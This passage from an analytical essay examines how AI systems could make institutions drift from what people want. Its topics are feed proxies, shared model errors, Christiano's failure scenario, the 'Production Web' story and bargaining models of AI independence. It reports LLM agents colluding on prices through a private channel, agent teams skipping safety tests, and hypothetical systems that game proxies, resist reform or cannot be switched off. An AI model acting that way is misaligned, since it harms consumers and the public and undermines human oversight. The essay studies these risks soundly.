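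An obvious fix is to rank posts by what users say they want. Milli and colleagues tested this by sorting roughly twenty tweets per person according to that person's answers. The new selection was less angry and less partisan, but almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by political opponents, and hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. With a larger pool of tweets, the platform might have found civil posts from opponents that users would have welcomed. Even then, what people say they want to read is another proxy, and it can leave out things they need to know as voters.

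Newer studies mostly find that clicks are a poor guide to what people want. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, recruited Americans aged 18 to 24. Of the 38 who passed the other checks, 34 showed a gap between the news they said they wanted and the posts they engaged with. The 20 who took part in the final study said they wanted high-quality information but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. When they designed a feed for an imaginary person, they chose better sources and found the result more satisfying than a feed built for engagement. The study can't show how common the gap is, because the sample was small and the researchers excluded people without one.

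How people are asked what they want also affects the answer. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants preferred a feed built from an interview about their wishes 48% of the time and a baseline feed 29%. When participants stated their wishes through a structured manual procedure instead, the figures were 33% and 28%, too close to show a real preference. A platform that ran a cheap survey could wrongly conclude that users don't want a different feed.

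Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) switched X's algorithmic feed on for some users and off for others. The experiment involved 4,965 active US users in 2023, according to Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*. The algorithmic feed increased engagement and made traditional news outlets less prominent, Nature Asia reports. X has since replaced its ranking model, so the size of these effects may have changed.

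### Can operators keep repairing their targets?

Operators do replace bad proxies. YouTube used to recommend videos that people were likely to click on, which rewarded misleading titles. In 2012 it switched to the time people spent watching. YouTube kept the change even though views immediately fell by 20%, as its engineer Cristos Goodrow recalled in *On YouTube's Recommendation System* (2021). Later it surveyed viewers and gave weight to the time they considered well spent. Most people don't answer surveys, so a model predicts how the rest would have answered.

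YouTube's record is a good reason to doubt any account in which an institution chooses a proxy once and pursues it to disaster. The company did roughly what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend. But it also decided for itself what would count as an improvement, and a better measure of what keeps viewers loyal is an improvement for YouTube whether or not it benefits voters. The economist Kasy (2025), in *The means of prediction and the production function of AI*, thinks the debate about badly measured objectives misses the main issue. He argues that AI is usually controversial because people disagree about the objective, and that whoever controls the data, computing power, expertise and energy gets to choose it.

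Jason Burton, a researcher quoted in the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*, concludes from an experiment that designers can build feeds that neither divide nor mislead people. The article warns that platforms may hesitate to adopt such feeds if doing so threatens their business. However, Kasy's argument applies better to feeds than to the welfare ministry. A minister and a claimant may both want correct decisions, yet the ministry may still target the number of cases closed because nobody has found a cheap way to count correct decisions.

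Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) contains the best-known argument that such repairs will eventually fail. Christiano compares persuading Bob to vote for Alice with helping Bob work out whether he should. Persuasion produces observable results within days, so a machine can try thousands of messages and keep those that work. But Bob might learn only in twenty years, if ever, whether Alice would help create the society he wants. Trial and error is therefore useless for the second task, which requires someone to understand the question.

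Institutions already favour goals that are easy to measure over goals that are hard to measure. Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap, because it can try far more strategies than human staff can. A police force that wants fewer reported crimes can prevent crime or discourage people from reporting it. A chief constable might think of a few ways to discourage reporting, but would probably be too ashamed to use most of them. A system that searches millions of policies for ones that reduce reports could find many more, and it would not rule out the shameful ones unless someone designed it to.

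Christiano expects that people will at first recognise these problems, improve the proxies and ban the worst abuses. But after each ban, systems will search for the best strategy it does not cover, and the strategies will become harder to understand. Eventually the repair work will become too complex for people, who will hand it to machines. These machines also learn by trial and error and need a measurable target, such as the number of abuses found, so the same problem will arise in the repair work. Christiano adds that people may never all agree at any one moment that things have gone wrong, and that the systems themselves may later resist attempts at reform.

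His essay includes no data or timetable, and there are some historical reasons to doubt it. In the early days of computing, the mathematician George Dantzig used his new optimisation method to plan his own diet. The first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next answer included 200 stock cubes a day. After a few more rounds he gave up on the method and ate sensibly. People have generally done the same with other powerful new methods, finding out where they give silly answers and not using them there.

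Dantzig could catch his computer's mistake more easily than a ministry might. The computer only advised him, so he could reject the vinegar before drinking any, and the advice was obviously absurd. A benefits system that acts without human approval might make a form slightly more confusing because that reduces the cost per case. This mistake would affect claimants before anyone noticed it, and it would look like ordinary bureaucracy.

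The line Christiano drew between measurable and unmeasurable goals has also become less sharp since 2019. Milli and colleagues used GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, to judge the anger and hostility in the tweets from their audit, and its ratings led to broadly the same findings as the human readers' ratings. A ministry could have a model read every refusal letter and judge whether it is fair and clear. The target could then include some of what cases closed per euro leaves out, at a price a finance minister might accept. But the model's judgment would still be a proxy, and rewarding it would push the benefits system to write letters that the model rates as fair, whether or not they are.

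## How could separate AI systems push several institutions in the same direction?

A badly chosen target is enough to lead one institution astray. If the feed, the AI tutor and the benefits system in the imaginary country all went wrong independently, they would probably do so in different ways, and citizens could use the healthier institutions to repair the others. For example, good schools and an honest press help voters deal with a bad ministry. Joint drift is more worrying because it leaves citizens with fewer healthy institutions to repair the others with.

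Separate AI systems can push several institutions in the same direction without a conspiracy. They can share an underlying model and therefore its errors. One system's output can become another's input or training data. Competition can reward every operator that stops waiting for human approval. AI agents can also interact directly and produce results that none of their operators chose.

### The same mistake in several places

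Suppose that a benefits system, a news platform's chatbot and an AI tutor all run on the same language model, which has wrongly learned that people with casual jobs cannot claim sickness benefit. The benefits system refuses a cleaner's claim. She asks the chatbot, which gives her the same rule, and her son's AI tutor repeats it in a civics lesson. She gives up because three seemingly independent sources agree.

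In 2021, Kleinberg and Raghavan formally analyzed what happens when many decision-makers use the same scoring rule. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), they showed that the rule can seem best to each decision-maker yet leave society worse off than a variety of less precise judgments would, because everyone who uses it makes the same mistakes. Agents that run on the same model also tend to make the same arbitrary choices. In an experiment described in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 18 of 30 agents independently building a game named their version of the code "mvp-game-loop".

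Different suppliers would help the cleaner less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. The cleaner also cannot count on finding a model that knows the law well. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without internet access, and none scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness when it answered in its own words.

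Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models from 21 providers the same mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 5.2% of them, more than twice the 2.3% that Chen predicted from how often pairs of models fail together. The 5.2% figure is imprecise because it rests on only 17 problems. If AI systems also fail together on some claimants' cases, a claimant with such a case could consult all of them without getting the right answer.

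Shared errors also make one model a less reliable grader of another's refusal letters. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrates less accurate models, because it marks wrong answers as correct when it would have made the same mistakes.

None of this proves that the models depend on each other. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two unrelated models will also agree more than chance predicts if both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones. Shared errors harm the cleaner whatever their cause, but the cause matters when comparing models with human caseworkers, who may find the same claims hard. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models to forecast the answers to 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between typical human forecasters. Yet the models' errors fell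 on much the same topics as the errors people made before ChatGPT existed. That comparison covers only five topics, but it suggests that the models learned biases people already had.

A shared model can benefit some people as well as harm others. Kim and colleagues simulated employers that used AI to screen CVs and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. Even when 20 employers each picked a model at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If each employer had instead chosen applicants independently at random, almost everyone would have had an interview. But in a fuller simulation, in which each employer had one job to fill, the applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when all employers used a single model, because anyone the model favoured had several offers to choose from. A welfare claimant has only one ministry to apply to and so faces the harm without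 this benefit.

### Outputs that become inputs

The three systems could also start with different flaws and pass them to one another. Suppose the feed promotes stories about benefit fraud because readers react to them. Readers then report more of their neighbours to the ministry, whose system learns from these reports which claims to investigate. The extra investigations uncover more fraud, which gives the feed more stories. The tutor bases its civics exercises on recent news, so pupils learn that fraud is widespread. Every system is working normally, and the ministry's data appear to confirm what people have been reading.

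Critch and Russell describe a similar loop in a fictional story. Employers use an algorithm to reject applicants who seem likely to be arrested. Some of these people stay unemployed and steal to get by. The police use the same algorithm and investigate unemployed people more closely. The resulting arrests make the algorithm's next predictions look right.

Training data can pass behavior between AI systems even when the companies that make them never exchange anything directly. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile, hostile persona that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that models from other companies, including Llama 3.1, would adopt the same persona after a few lines of prompting. In *Memetic Capture*, Sahoo (2026) treats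 Sydney as a small example of AI taking over the transmission of culture. He argues that a distorted culture then distorts politics, because people's values shape how they govern.

Neither paper measures such an effect, and Kulveit and colleagues describe the actual harm from the Sydney persona as small. AI companies noticed Sydney and now usually modify their products to prevent such personas. A slight bias in how models describe welfare claimants would attract far less attention than a hostile chatbot.

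Spiro looked for this kind of spread among human forecasters, using 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch. The forecasts moved towards the answers the models later gave, but after accounting for movement towards the truth, the remaining shift was too small to distinguish from chance. This is weak evidence against the worry, because the study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Unlike most people who read a news feed, the forecasters were also more accurate than the models and had little reason to copy them.

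### Competition and the production web

Institutions can drift in the same direction without affecting each other if they are all under pressure to save time and money. If one platform has an editor spend twenty minutes checking each fast-spreading story and its rival publishes at once, readers go to the rival, and the first platform drops the check. A school authority that has teachers review the AI tutor's lesson plans pays for staff hours that a neighbouring authority doesn't. The ministry's claimants can't go elsewhere, but the finance minister can compare its cost per case with that of other countries. In each institution, the person who slows the work is also the one most likely to notice a mistake.

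Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that keep strict human oversight to lose out to firms that don't, and states to face similar pressure from other states. Their forecast holds only where oversight costs more than the mistakes it prevents. Klarna, for example, went back to hiring people after its AI assistant handled unusual cases badly.

Critch and Russell describe an extreme case of this pressure in a story called "The Production Web". Companies buy software that advises managers, and the managers find they can let it run their staff. A later version for engineers can upgrade the management software. Prices fall and most people live better. Companies that keep people in charge cannot match the automated ones, so they automate or close.

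The automated companies prefer to trade with one another because those deals close faster. Eventually, those in materials, construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing can together supply everything they need. Each pursues a mixture of profit, size, market share and status that its software learned by imitating human managers. Even board members can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time it becomes clear that the companies are using up farmland and drinking water, people depend on them too heavily to switch them off.

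Each company in this story automates its own work and prefers fast partners. Both choices are sensible and no company goes rogue, but people fail to agree on when to slow down. Once the companies no longer need human workers or customers, they have no commercial reason to protect people.

That last step is the most doubtful. A company that sells to people usually loses sales if it harms them, so the danger arises only once the loop has closed almost completely. The preference for fast partners is much more plausible. If the benefits system gets an answer from a school's enrolment software in a second and from a small college's secretary in a week, it will tend to send claimants to the school, even when the college's course would suit them better.

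### Agents that deal with each other

Critch and Russell describe how, in the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms from many companies interacted in a way that took more than a trillion dollars off the value of the US stock market within minutes. People were able to step in afterwards and reverse the damage.

Sellers' algorithms can also learn not to compete. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues let simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs could not communicate, and nobody had told them to cooperate, but they settled on prices above the competitive level. If one cut its price, the other did too, and both then gradually raised their prices again.

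Anthropic tested groups of three to eight language-model agents in a Bertrand game, where sellers of the same product set prices and buyers go to the cheapest, so competition should push prices down towards cost. Each agent was told to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they used a public list to match each other's prices to the penny. The private agreements are stronger evidence of collusion than the matching prices, because fierce competitors also end up charging the same. If a school authority and a welfare ministry both buy training courses from companies whose agents set the prices, both could overpay even if no executive agreed to fix prices.

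Even agents that share a goal can do worse together than alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compares a single agent with a team of nine on the same jobs. The team had a project manager and eight programmers, and all the agents ran on the same Claude model. One job was to build a news recommender that picks 50 articles from a set of 90, with at most 5% misinformation and at least five million views. The most popular articles were mostly misinformation, so no selection could meet both goals and the agents had to decide which mattered more.

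The researchers ran each version about 30 times for each of five models. On average, the teams' recommenders let through 3 to 17 percentage points more misinformation than those built by single agents. In another task, the agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The teams' programs caught a smaller share of the sick patients, with gaps ranging from about 1 to 59 percentage points. The most capable model had the largest gap on sepsis and the smallest on news, so an operator cannot predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent.

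The programmers in a team tended to keep to their own part. Teams were less likely to test the finished program or to fix the harm they found. This explained most of the gap in the sepsis task, but the link was weaker for the recommender. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The most effective approach was to put one agent in charge of safety for the whole system and have the project manager write down the safety requirements before the work began.

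The platform, the school authority and the ministry resemble such a team, since each looks after its own part and nobody tests the whole. But the fix would be hard to copy, because a single authority responsible for the press, schools and welfare would have more power than most democracies would want to give anyone.

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that work for different people, which is closer to the case of separate institutions. They tested five models in 77 scenarios where people compete for a computing budget, clinic appointments, a shared booking or a place in a queue of software changes. In all four settings, a single agent serving everyone did better on average than a team in which each person had their own agent.

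In the computing budget task, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible result, while the single agent achieved 64%. Agents in larger teams often left the work to others. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. In the clinic task, when the facts about an urgent patient arrived over several calls, the single Opus 5 agent succeeded in 85% of cases and the team in 70%. For 80% of the patients the team missed, at least one agent had all the facts about their urgency by the end, so lack of information was usually not the problem.

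Simple instructions fixed much of this. The researchers told every agent to book urgent patients for the same day, act on what it heard from other callers and finish the booking before ending the call. The Opus 5 team's success rate across all clinic scenarios then rose from about 71% to 95%, compared with 84% for the single agent without those instructions.

Most of these are failures of coordination rather than drift. A clinic can lose track of patients without moving further from what patients want each year. The recommender experiment is more relevant to joint drift, because with all five models the teams gave up accuracy in favour of views.

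### When institutions correct each other

People usually count on institutions to check one another. Parliaments regulate platforms, the press exposes misconduct in ministries, and schools teach pupils to judge what they read. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions can influence one another whether or not the result serves human values, so the connections that normally help can also do harm. For example, tobacco companies used their money to influence both governments and public attitudes for decades. The argument is fair, but the same connections can also help correct such harm. Many governments eventually taxed cigarettes heavily and banned their advertising, and attitudes to smoking changed too.

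An institution that corrects a problem elsewhere can also take on a burden itself. Kulveit and colleagues imagine that AI takes over people's jobs and the state supports them from the wealth AI generates. This replaces their lost income, but they now depend on the state for money while the state depends less on their taxes. If the state also drifts from their interests, they will have lost much of their leverage over it.

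In the imaginary country, parliament might respond to misleading stories by letting a ministry decide which stories the feed may promote. This might improve the feed, but the government could then also hold back a story about wrongly refused benefit claims. A gentler response would be to teach pupils to recognise misleading stories in the feed, though this would take hours from other subjects. If the AI tutor taught these lessons using the same model as the feed, pupils would be relying on the model to check its own output.

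### A toy model of coupling

A small calculation with invented numbers illustrates why the strength of these connections matters. Three institutions each pick up the same amount of new drift, s, every year. They also correct some of their old drift and retain 0.6 of it. For an isolated institution:

next year's drift = 0.6 × this year's drift + s

Drift settles at 2.5s, because removing 40% of 2.5s exactly cancels the new s. Now let each institution also pass a fraction c of its drift to each of the other two. Since all three are alike, each receives 2c times its own drift:

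next year's drift = (0.6 + 2c) × this year's drift + s

| Old drift retained | Passed to each of the others (c) | Multiplier | Drift settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 2.5s |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5s |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 1.1 | never |
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 10s |

Weak coupling doubles the drift. When the coupling c reaches 0.2, the multiplier is 1 and drift grows without limit, even though each institution corrects itself as much as before. An inspector who examined only the ministry would still find it removing 40% of its own old drift every year. If each institution corrects itself more strongly, retaining only 0.4 of its own drift each year, the growth stops, but at four times the level of the isolated institutions.

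The result depends on all three drifting the same way. If instead the feed picked up s each year, the ministry −s and the schools nothing, the feed and the ministry would settle at 2.5s and −2.5s in isolation. With c at 0.1, they would settle at 2s and −2s, because each pulls the other back. This kind of coupling therefore amplifies a common drift and dampens opposite ones. A shared model or shared competitive pressure points institutions' drift in the same direction, so it is most dangerous when they are closely coupled.

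Real drift can't be reduced to a single number, and nobody has measured c for a real press, school system and welfare office. People may also correct drift more strongly as it gets worse, which could stop the growth that the model predicts.

### Do rivals keep each other in check?

One objection is that rivals have an interest in exposing each other's failures. A platform could win readers by showing that a competitor misleads them, and an opposition party could campaign on refused benefit claims. In the toy model, this would make c negative, because each institution would push back against the others' drift. With c at −0.1, drift settles at about 1.7s, lower than if the institutions had no contact.

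Whether contact helps depends partly on how differently the rivals respond to what they learn. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave each of sixteen agents a job to complete at one of two services with limited capacity. When a shared report showed how many agents had used each service, all sixteen went to the larger one. The larger service turned away ten, which all moved to the smaller one, and the eight still waiting after that all moved back. Agents without the report finished sooner.

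But the same kind of report was valuable when the larger service broke down and then recovered, because agents could learn from it that someone had succeeded there. With one model, agents missed 20% of their deadlines with the report and 74% without it. They needed the shared information, but they also needed to react to it differently. In a later test, the researchers gave the agents in a group either identical or different numbers, without saying what the numbers were for. With two of the models, different numbers were enough to spread the agents across both services and get more jobs done.

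News of a fault in the welfare ministry needs to reach people who will react differently, such as a reporter, a judge and an opposition politician. If they all ask the same model how to interpret it, they may draw the same wrong conclusion.

For competition to correct a problem, a rival must also gain from correcting it. The pricing agents were rivals, but they could earn more by keeping prices high together. Two platforms that both depend on attention may compete to promote the angriest story instead of the most accurate one. Competition also mainly protects people who can leave. Because claimants can't leave, they depend on someone else finding it worthwhile to take up their case.

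Discovering that a case exists requires an independent source. A newspaper that sends a reporter to a benefits office for a week can contradict the ministry's figures. If it has an AI system summarise the ministry's press releases instead, the newspaper will mostly repeat what the ministry says.

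## Why might institutions stop answering to people they no longer need?

A welfare claimant who cannot take her claim to another ministry depends on somebody else to take up her case. In the past, that was often an official the minister needed. Kulveit and colleagues think institutions have treated people well largely because of this kind of need, and they expect AI to end both the need and the good treatment.

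### The argument in six claims

Their argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will. *(Empirical)*
2. People keep them that way through explicit control, such as voting, and through implicit control, because these systems need human work and thought. *(Empirical)*
3. If the systems need people less, both kinds of control will weaken and the results may drift away from what people want. *(Forecast)*
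4. Where the systems already reward results that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively. *(Forecast)*
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can make the others worse. *(Empirical, but a forecast as to whether the harm will outweigh the help)*
6. If the systems go wrong together, people will lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and eventually perhaps the means to survive. *(Forecast, and the conclusion)*

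The conclusion also depends on a forecast missing from the list, that institutions will replace people with AI. Kulveit and colleagues argue for this separately. A company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers also pay taxes and follow safety rules for their staff that don't apply to software. And people stop training for jobs they expect to vanish. A ministry that plans to automate in five years has little reason to train caseworkers now, so by then it will have too few to do the work without AI.

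The empirical premises are also stronger than they may seem. They require that governments treated their citizens tolerably well because they needed them, not just that the need and the treatment coincided. Historical evidence can be used to test this.

### What states, media and schools have needed from people

A government that relies on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to keep them healthy, skilled and fairly content. If it relied mainly on taxes from AI companies' profits, it could neglect its citizens' skills without losing much money.

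The state has also needed soldiers and police. A ruler who mistreats the families they come from risks a coup, or an army that stands aside while others overthrow him. Individual soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Autonomous weapons would weaken both of these limits on a ruler's power, and surveillance software that predicts unrest might let the police stop a protest before it begins.

Officials have a quieter influence because they interpret the rules they apply. A caseworker might accept a late form from a claimant who was in hospital. Kulveit and colleagues point out that software appeals to governments partly because it doesn't take bribes, build up a power base or object on principle. Less bribery would be a real gain. Discretion has also done harm, because it lets officials ignore fair rules as well as cruel ones, and some have used it to turn away people they disliked. Automation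 removes that discretion, which prevents such abuses but also stops officials from protecting people from cruel rules.

In discussing culture, Kulveit and colleagues borrow from a theory in which ideas, customs and stories compete to spread. A recipe spreads because it is useful, while a conspiracy theory may spread because it frightens people. Until now, even harmful ideas have needed people to pass them on, so a belief that ruined its believers' community tended to die out with them. Once AI systems can write, select and pass on texts, a harmful idea could outlast the people it harms. Kulveit and colleagues accept that the need for human believers only loosely limited harmful ideas, since ideologies have driven people to genocide.

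The news feed in the imaginary country could run without reporters and editors, but it needs readers for as long as it sells advertising. People's influence through their attention should therefore outlast their influence through their work. But an institution that needs people's attention doesn't always give them what they want. Twitter needed its users' attention in 2023, and its ranking still showed them political posts that they wanted less than the most recent ones.

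Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments paid for education and extended political rights partly because they wanted skilled workers and motivated soldiers. If AI did most of the work and the fighting, a finance minister could reasonably ask whether mathematics lessons were still worth the money. Parents would still want the lessons, but they would have to rely on their votes to get them.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

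Kulveit and colleagues use the term *relative disempowerment* for cases where people stay as well off as before, or grow richer, while their share of influence shrinks. The welfare ministry might pay every claim within an hour and more generously than before, yet voters who wanted different rules would have no way to get them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with the position of Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever, though the cultures have little influence in the countries around them.

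In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs or keep basic freedoms, even in a rich economy. For example, AI companies might outbid them for land and energy while the ministry lets benefits fall behind food prices.

Many people might accept relative disempowerment. A benefits claimant who gets her money on time may not miss her influence over the ministry that pays her. But without that influence, she would keep her income only as long as whoever controls the ministry wanted to pay it. If they changed their mind, she could go from relative to absolute disempowerment without losing any more power.

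### Does oil money make governments less responsive?

The closest thing to a historical test comes from *rentier states*, whose governments get most of their revenue from sources such as oil instead of taxes on their citizens. If dependence on taxpayers keeps governments responsive, these states should be less democratic than others.

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested three explanations for how oil wealth might hinder democracy. Oil money might let a government keep taxes low and hand out favours, or pay for stronger security forces. It might also make a country rich without the social changes that usually encourage democracy. Ross found at least limited support for all three, but only the explanation about taxes and favours bears directly on the claim that governments answer less to taxpayers they don't need.

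Oil countries may differ from others in ways that have nothing to do with oil, so Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over long periods and compared each with its own past. They found that growing reliance on resources was not associated with authoritarian rule, and some results suggested a benefit.

*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) used the same data, which go back to 1800, but reached a different conclusion about recent decades. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept most of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better contracts on the companies. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers became democratic at almost exactly the same rate as other countries. After 1980, other countries became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers. This timing fits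 the idea that the damage comes from governments receiving oil money rather than from the presence of oil itself. *Taxation, non-tax revenue and democracy* (Prichard, Salardi and Segal, 2018) supports this idea with better data on public finances. It found that the effect comes mainly from changes in the make-up of government revenue and takes a long time to appear.

If oil money holds democracy back, countries should become more democratic as that money declines. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) examines 36 countries whose output had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Fifteen years after the peak, their democracy scores had risen by about nine percentage points relative to the general trend among these countries. Government revenue fell, pro-democracy protests became more common and elections grew more competitive.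 Andersen and colleagues are cautious about the cause, because other events could have coincided with the peaks. The countries remained much less democratic than those without oil.

Some scholars still reject the whole idea. Smith and Waldner (2021) argue that researchers have mistaken the results of particular events in the Middle East and North Africa for a worldwide pattern. In a separate article, summarised by the University of Virginia, they argue that survivorship bias distorts the comparison. Suppose oil helped small monarchies on the Arabian Peninsula become and remain independent states. Similar monarchies without oil would be missing from the data because their neighbours absorbed them, so oil would seem more closely linked to monarchy than it is.

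Resource wealth has probably worked against democracy since about 1980, though the effect may be largely regional. This is weaker evidence about AI than it first appears, because much of the research is about whether autocracies become democratic, while the worry about AI is that democracies will stop listening to their voters. Norway and Canada have produced a great deal of oil and remained democracies. However, Prichard and colleagues conclude that resource wealth works against democracy and doesn't merely preserve whatever regime is in place.

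Who collects the money also matters. A government that rents its AI from a foreign company may see little of the profit, much as oil-producing countries did before the 1970s. It would then still need its taxpayers, or it would run short of money. But the comparison with oil may also understate the danger, because AI could replace soldiers and tax inspectors, which oil never did.

### Schooling for obedience

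Kulveit and colleagues claim that governments provide universal schooling because they depend on their citizens, and they cite the political scientist Agustina Paglayan in support. Her research suggests that obedience was often what rulers needed from citizens.

Most mass schooling did not begin as a response to voters. Paglayan found that, on average, more than two-thirds of school-age children were already in primary school ten years before their country first became democratic. In her data on 40 European and Latin American countries from 1828 to 2015, civil wars raised enrolment by about 11 percentage points in the long run, from around 20% before the war. After Chile's civil war of 1859, the central government concentrated its new schools in the provinces that had rebelled. A century earlier, Frederick II of Prussia wanted country children to learn enough not to steal or murder, but not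 so much that they would leave for the cities to become clerks.

*Implications of "Raised to Obey" for the study of autocracies*, which summarises Paglayan's 2024 book, gives elites' fear of the masses as the main motive for mass schooling. In *The Exceptionally Important Role of American Schools*, the book's reviewer in Education Next asks whether some mass protests are illegitimate because they threaten rules that everyone depends on, not just those in power. If so, teaching children to respect those rules may also serve their families.

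Paglayan's evidence supports only half of the claim that institutions answer to people they need. Rulers needed the cooperation of the poor, so they spent money on them. But they spent it on making children docile, which is not the same as giving families what they wanted. A government can get people's cooperation by serving them or by training them to cooperate, and a feed can get its readers' attention in similar ways.

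Schooling can also have effects that rulers never intended. Kulveit and colleagues think autocrats' investment in education in South Korea and Taiwan helped bring about democracy there two generations later.

This makes the forecast for AI less certain. A government with automated police might not care what poor children believe, and could stop paying for their schools. For the same reason, it might leave teachers freer than Frederick did. Or it might decide that an AI tutor is a cheap way to teach obedience. The history of schooling does little to help us choose between these forecasts, because no past government could keep order without people.

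### A model of bargaining with AI

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) uses mathematics to test the hope that people and AI will stay on good terms because each needs the other. In biology, *mutualism* is a relationship that benefits both partners.

In the model, people and an AI divide one unit of resources. People receive a share x and the AI receives the rest. The AI is fully productive only if people get at least a minimum share, m, which keeps human workers and infrastructure going:

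AI's output = κ × (1 − x) if x is at least m

AI's output = κ × θ × (1 − x) if x is less than m

Here κ is the AI's capability, and θ is its independence, which runs from 0, where it can produce nothing without people, to 1, where people add nothing. The benefit people get from their share of resources, x, is 1 − e^(−sx), where s is how productive resources are in their hands. Before AI, s was 1 and people had all the resources, so their benefit was 0.63. AI raises s, so people can get the same benefit from a smaller share, n. If s is 4, n is a quarter.

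The main theorem concerns an AI that doesn't care about people at all. A division that leaves both sides better off than they would be without each other exists only if:

θ < 1 − max(m, n)

The AI will never give up more than people's cooperation adds, which is a fraction 1 − θ of its full output, where θ measures the AI's independence. Suppose people need a quarter of the resources. If θ is 0.5, the AI gains from any deal that leaves people less than half, so both sides can benefit. If θ is 0.8, the AI will give up less than a fifth, so no deal it would accept gives people what they need.

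The condition no longer depends on the AI's capability. If an AI becomes ten times more powerful but needs people just as much, the room for agreement stays the same. For the imaginary ministry, the number of caseworkers it needs therefore matters more than how capable its software is.

People may also miss out on a good deal even when one is possible. If the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, it will offer them barely more than what they need to keep working or what they would have if talks broke down, whichever is higher. Suppose they would lose 30% of their old benefit if talks broke down. With the numbers above, they would end up about 30% worse off than before AI, even if the AI could produce nothing without them.

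People also have leverage if they can impose costs, for example through a strike or a blockade. The most the AI will give up is then 1 − θ plus the fraction of its full output that people could destroy. If the AI no longer needs people at all, they must be able to destroy more than a quarter of that output to get their quarter of the resources. A strike that does a fixed amount of damage becomes a smaller threat as the AI's output grows.

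People's leverage also depends on whether they can act together. Mohseni proves that if an AI can buy the same input from several identical groups, each group ends up no better off than it would have been without a deal. The owners of the only factory that makes a vital chip could therefore do well long after millions of replaceable workers had lost their leverage. An average over the whole population would not show this difference.

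If the AI becomes fully independent and people can no longer seriously harm its interests, people stay as well off as before only if it cares about them. The model represents this care as a weight between 0 and 1. When n is 0.25, the weight must be above 0.28 at a capability of 1, above 0.80 at 10 and above 0.97 at 100. These numbers depend on the units of measurement, so only the upward trend is meaningful. The required weight approaches 1 because Mohseni assumes that the AI can always use more resources. It need not approach 1 if the AI's goals have a limit, or if the resources people need shrink as fast as the AI's capability grows.

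The forecast depends even more on other assumptions. Mohseni assumes, without proving it, that more capable AI will be more independent, bargain harder and have less to fear from conflict with people. If the economy keeps creating tasks that only people can do, the dependence on people may never end. People would also be no worse off if an AI could get everything it wanted without taking what they have. Mohseni replies that an AI could hurt people without violence by bidding up the price of land, energy and materials.

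The benchmark is also narrower than the one Kulveit and colleagues use. In the basic model, people who are richer than before but have no say in anything count as better off, so relative disempowerment can look like success. In an extension, people value both what they consume and their ability to correct the AI, and some care is then necessary even if the AI's goals are limited.

### Would institutions protect the weaker party?

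An obvious objection to the model is that laws, courts and elections exist partly to protect people with little bargaining power. Mohseni's reply depends on who the stronger party is. If AI remains a tool, as in the imaginary country, the stronger party is whoever controls it, and everyone else depends on how much that party cares about them.

If AI systems act on their own behalf, the law might give them rights to own property and make contracts. They would then have a reason to keep their promises as long as future trade was worth more to them than cheating, but trade with people who had nothing to offer would be worth nothing to them. Courts could also punish cheating, but this works only while the penalty is large compared with what the cheater can produce. If a law still binds AI systems after people have lost all their leverage, something must be enforcing it. Mohseni argues that the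 enforcer would be either another AI, in which case it matters whether that AI cares about people, or a constraint inside the AI itself, which is a form of alignment.

The reply follows from the model, but the model includes only leverage and care as reasons for the strong to give anything to the weak. Democracies already spend large sums on retired and severely disabled people whose work they don't need. Some of that spending is motivated by care, and some comes from elections, because a politician who cuts pensions may lose office.

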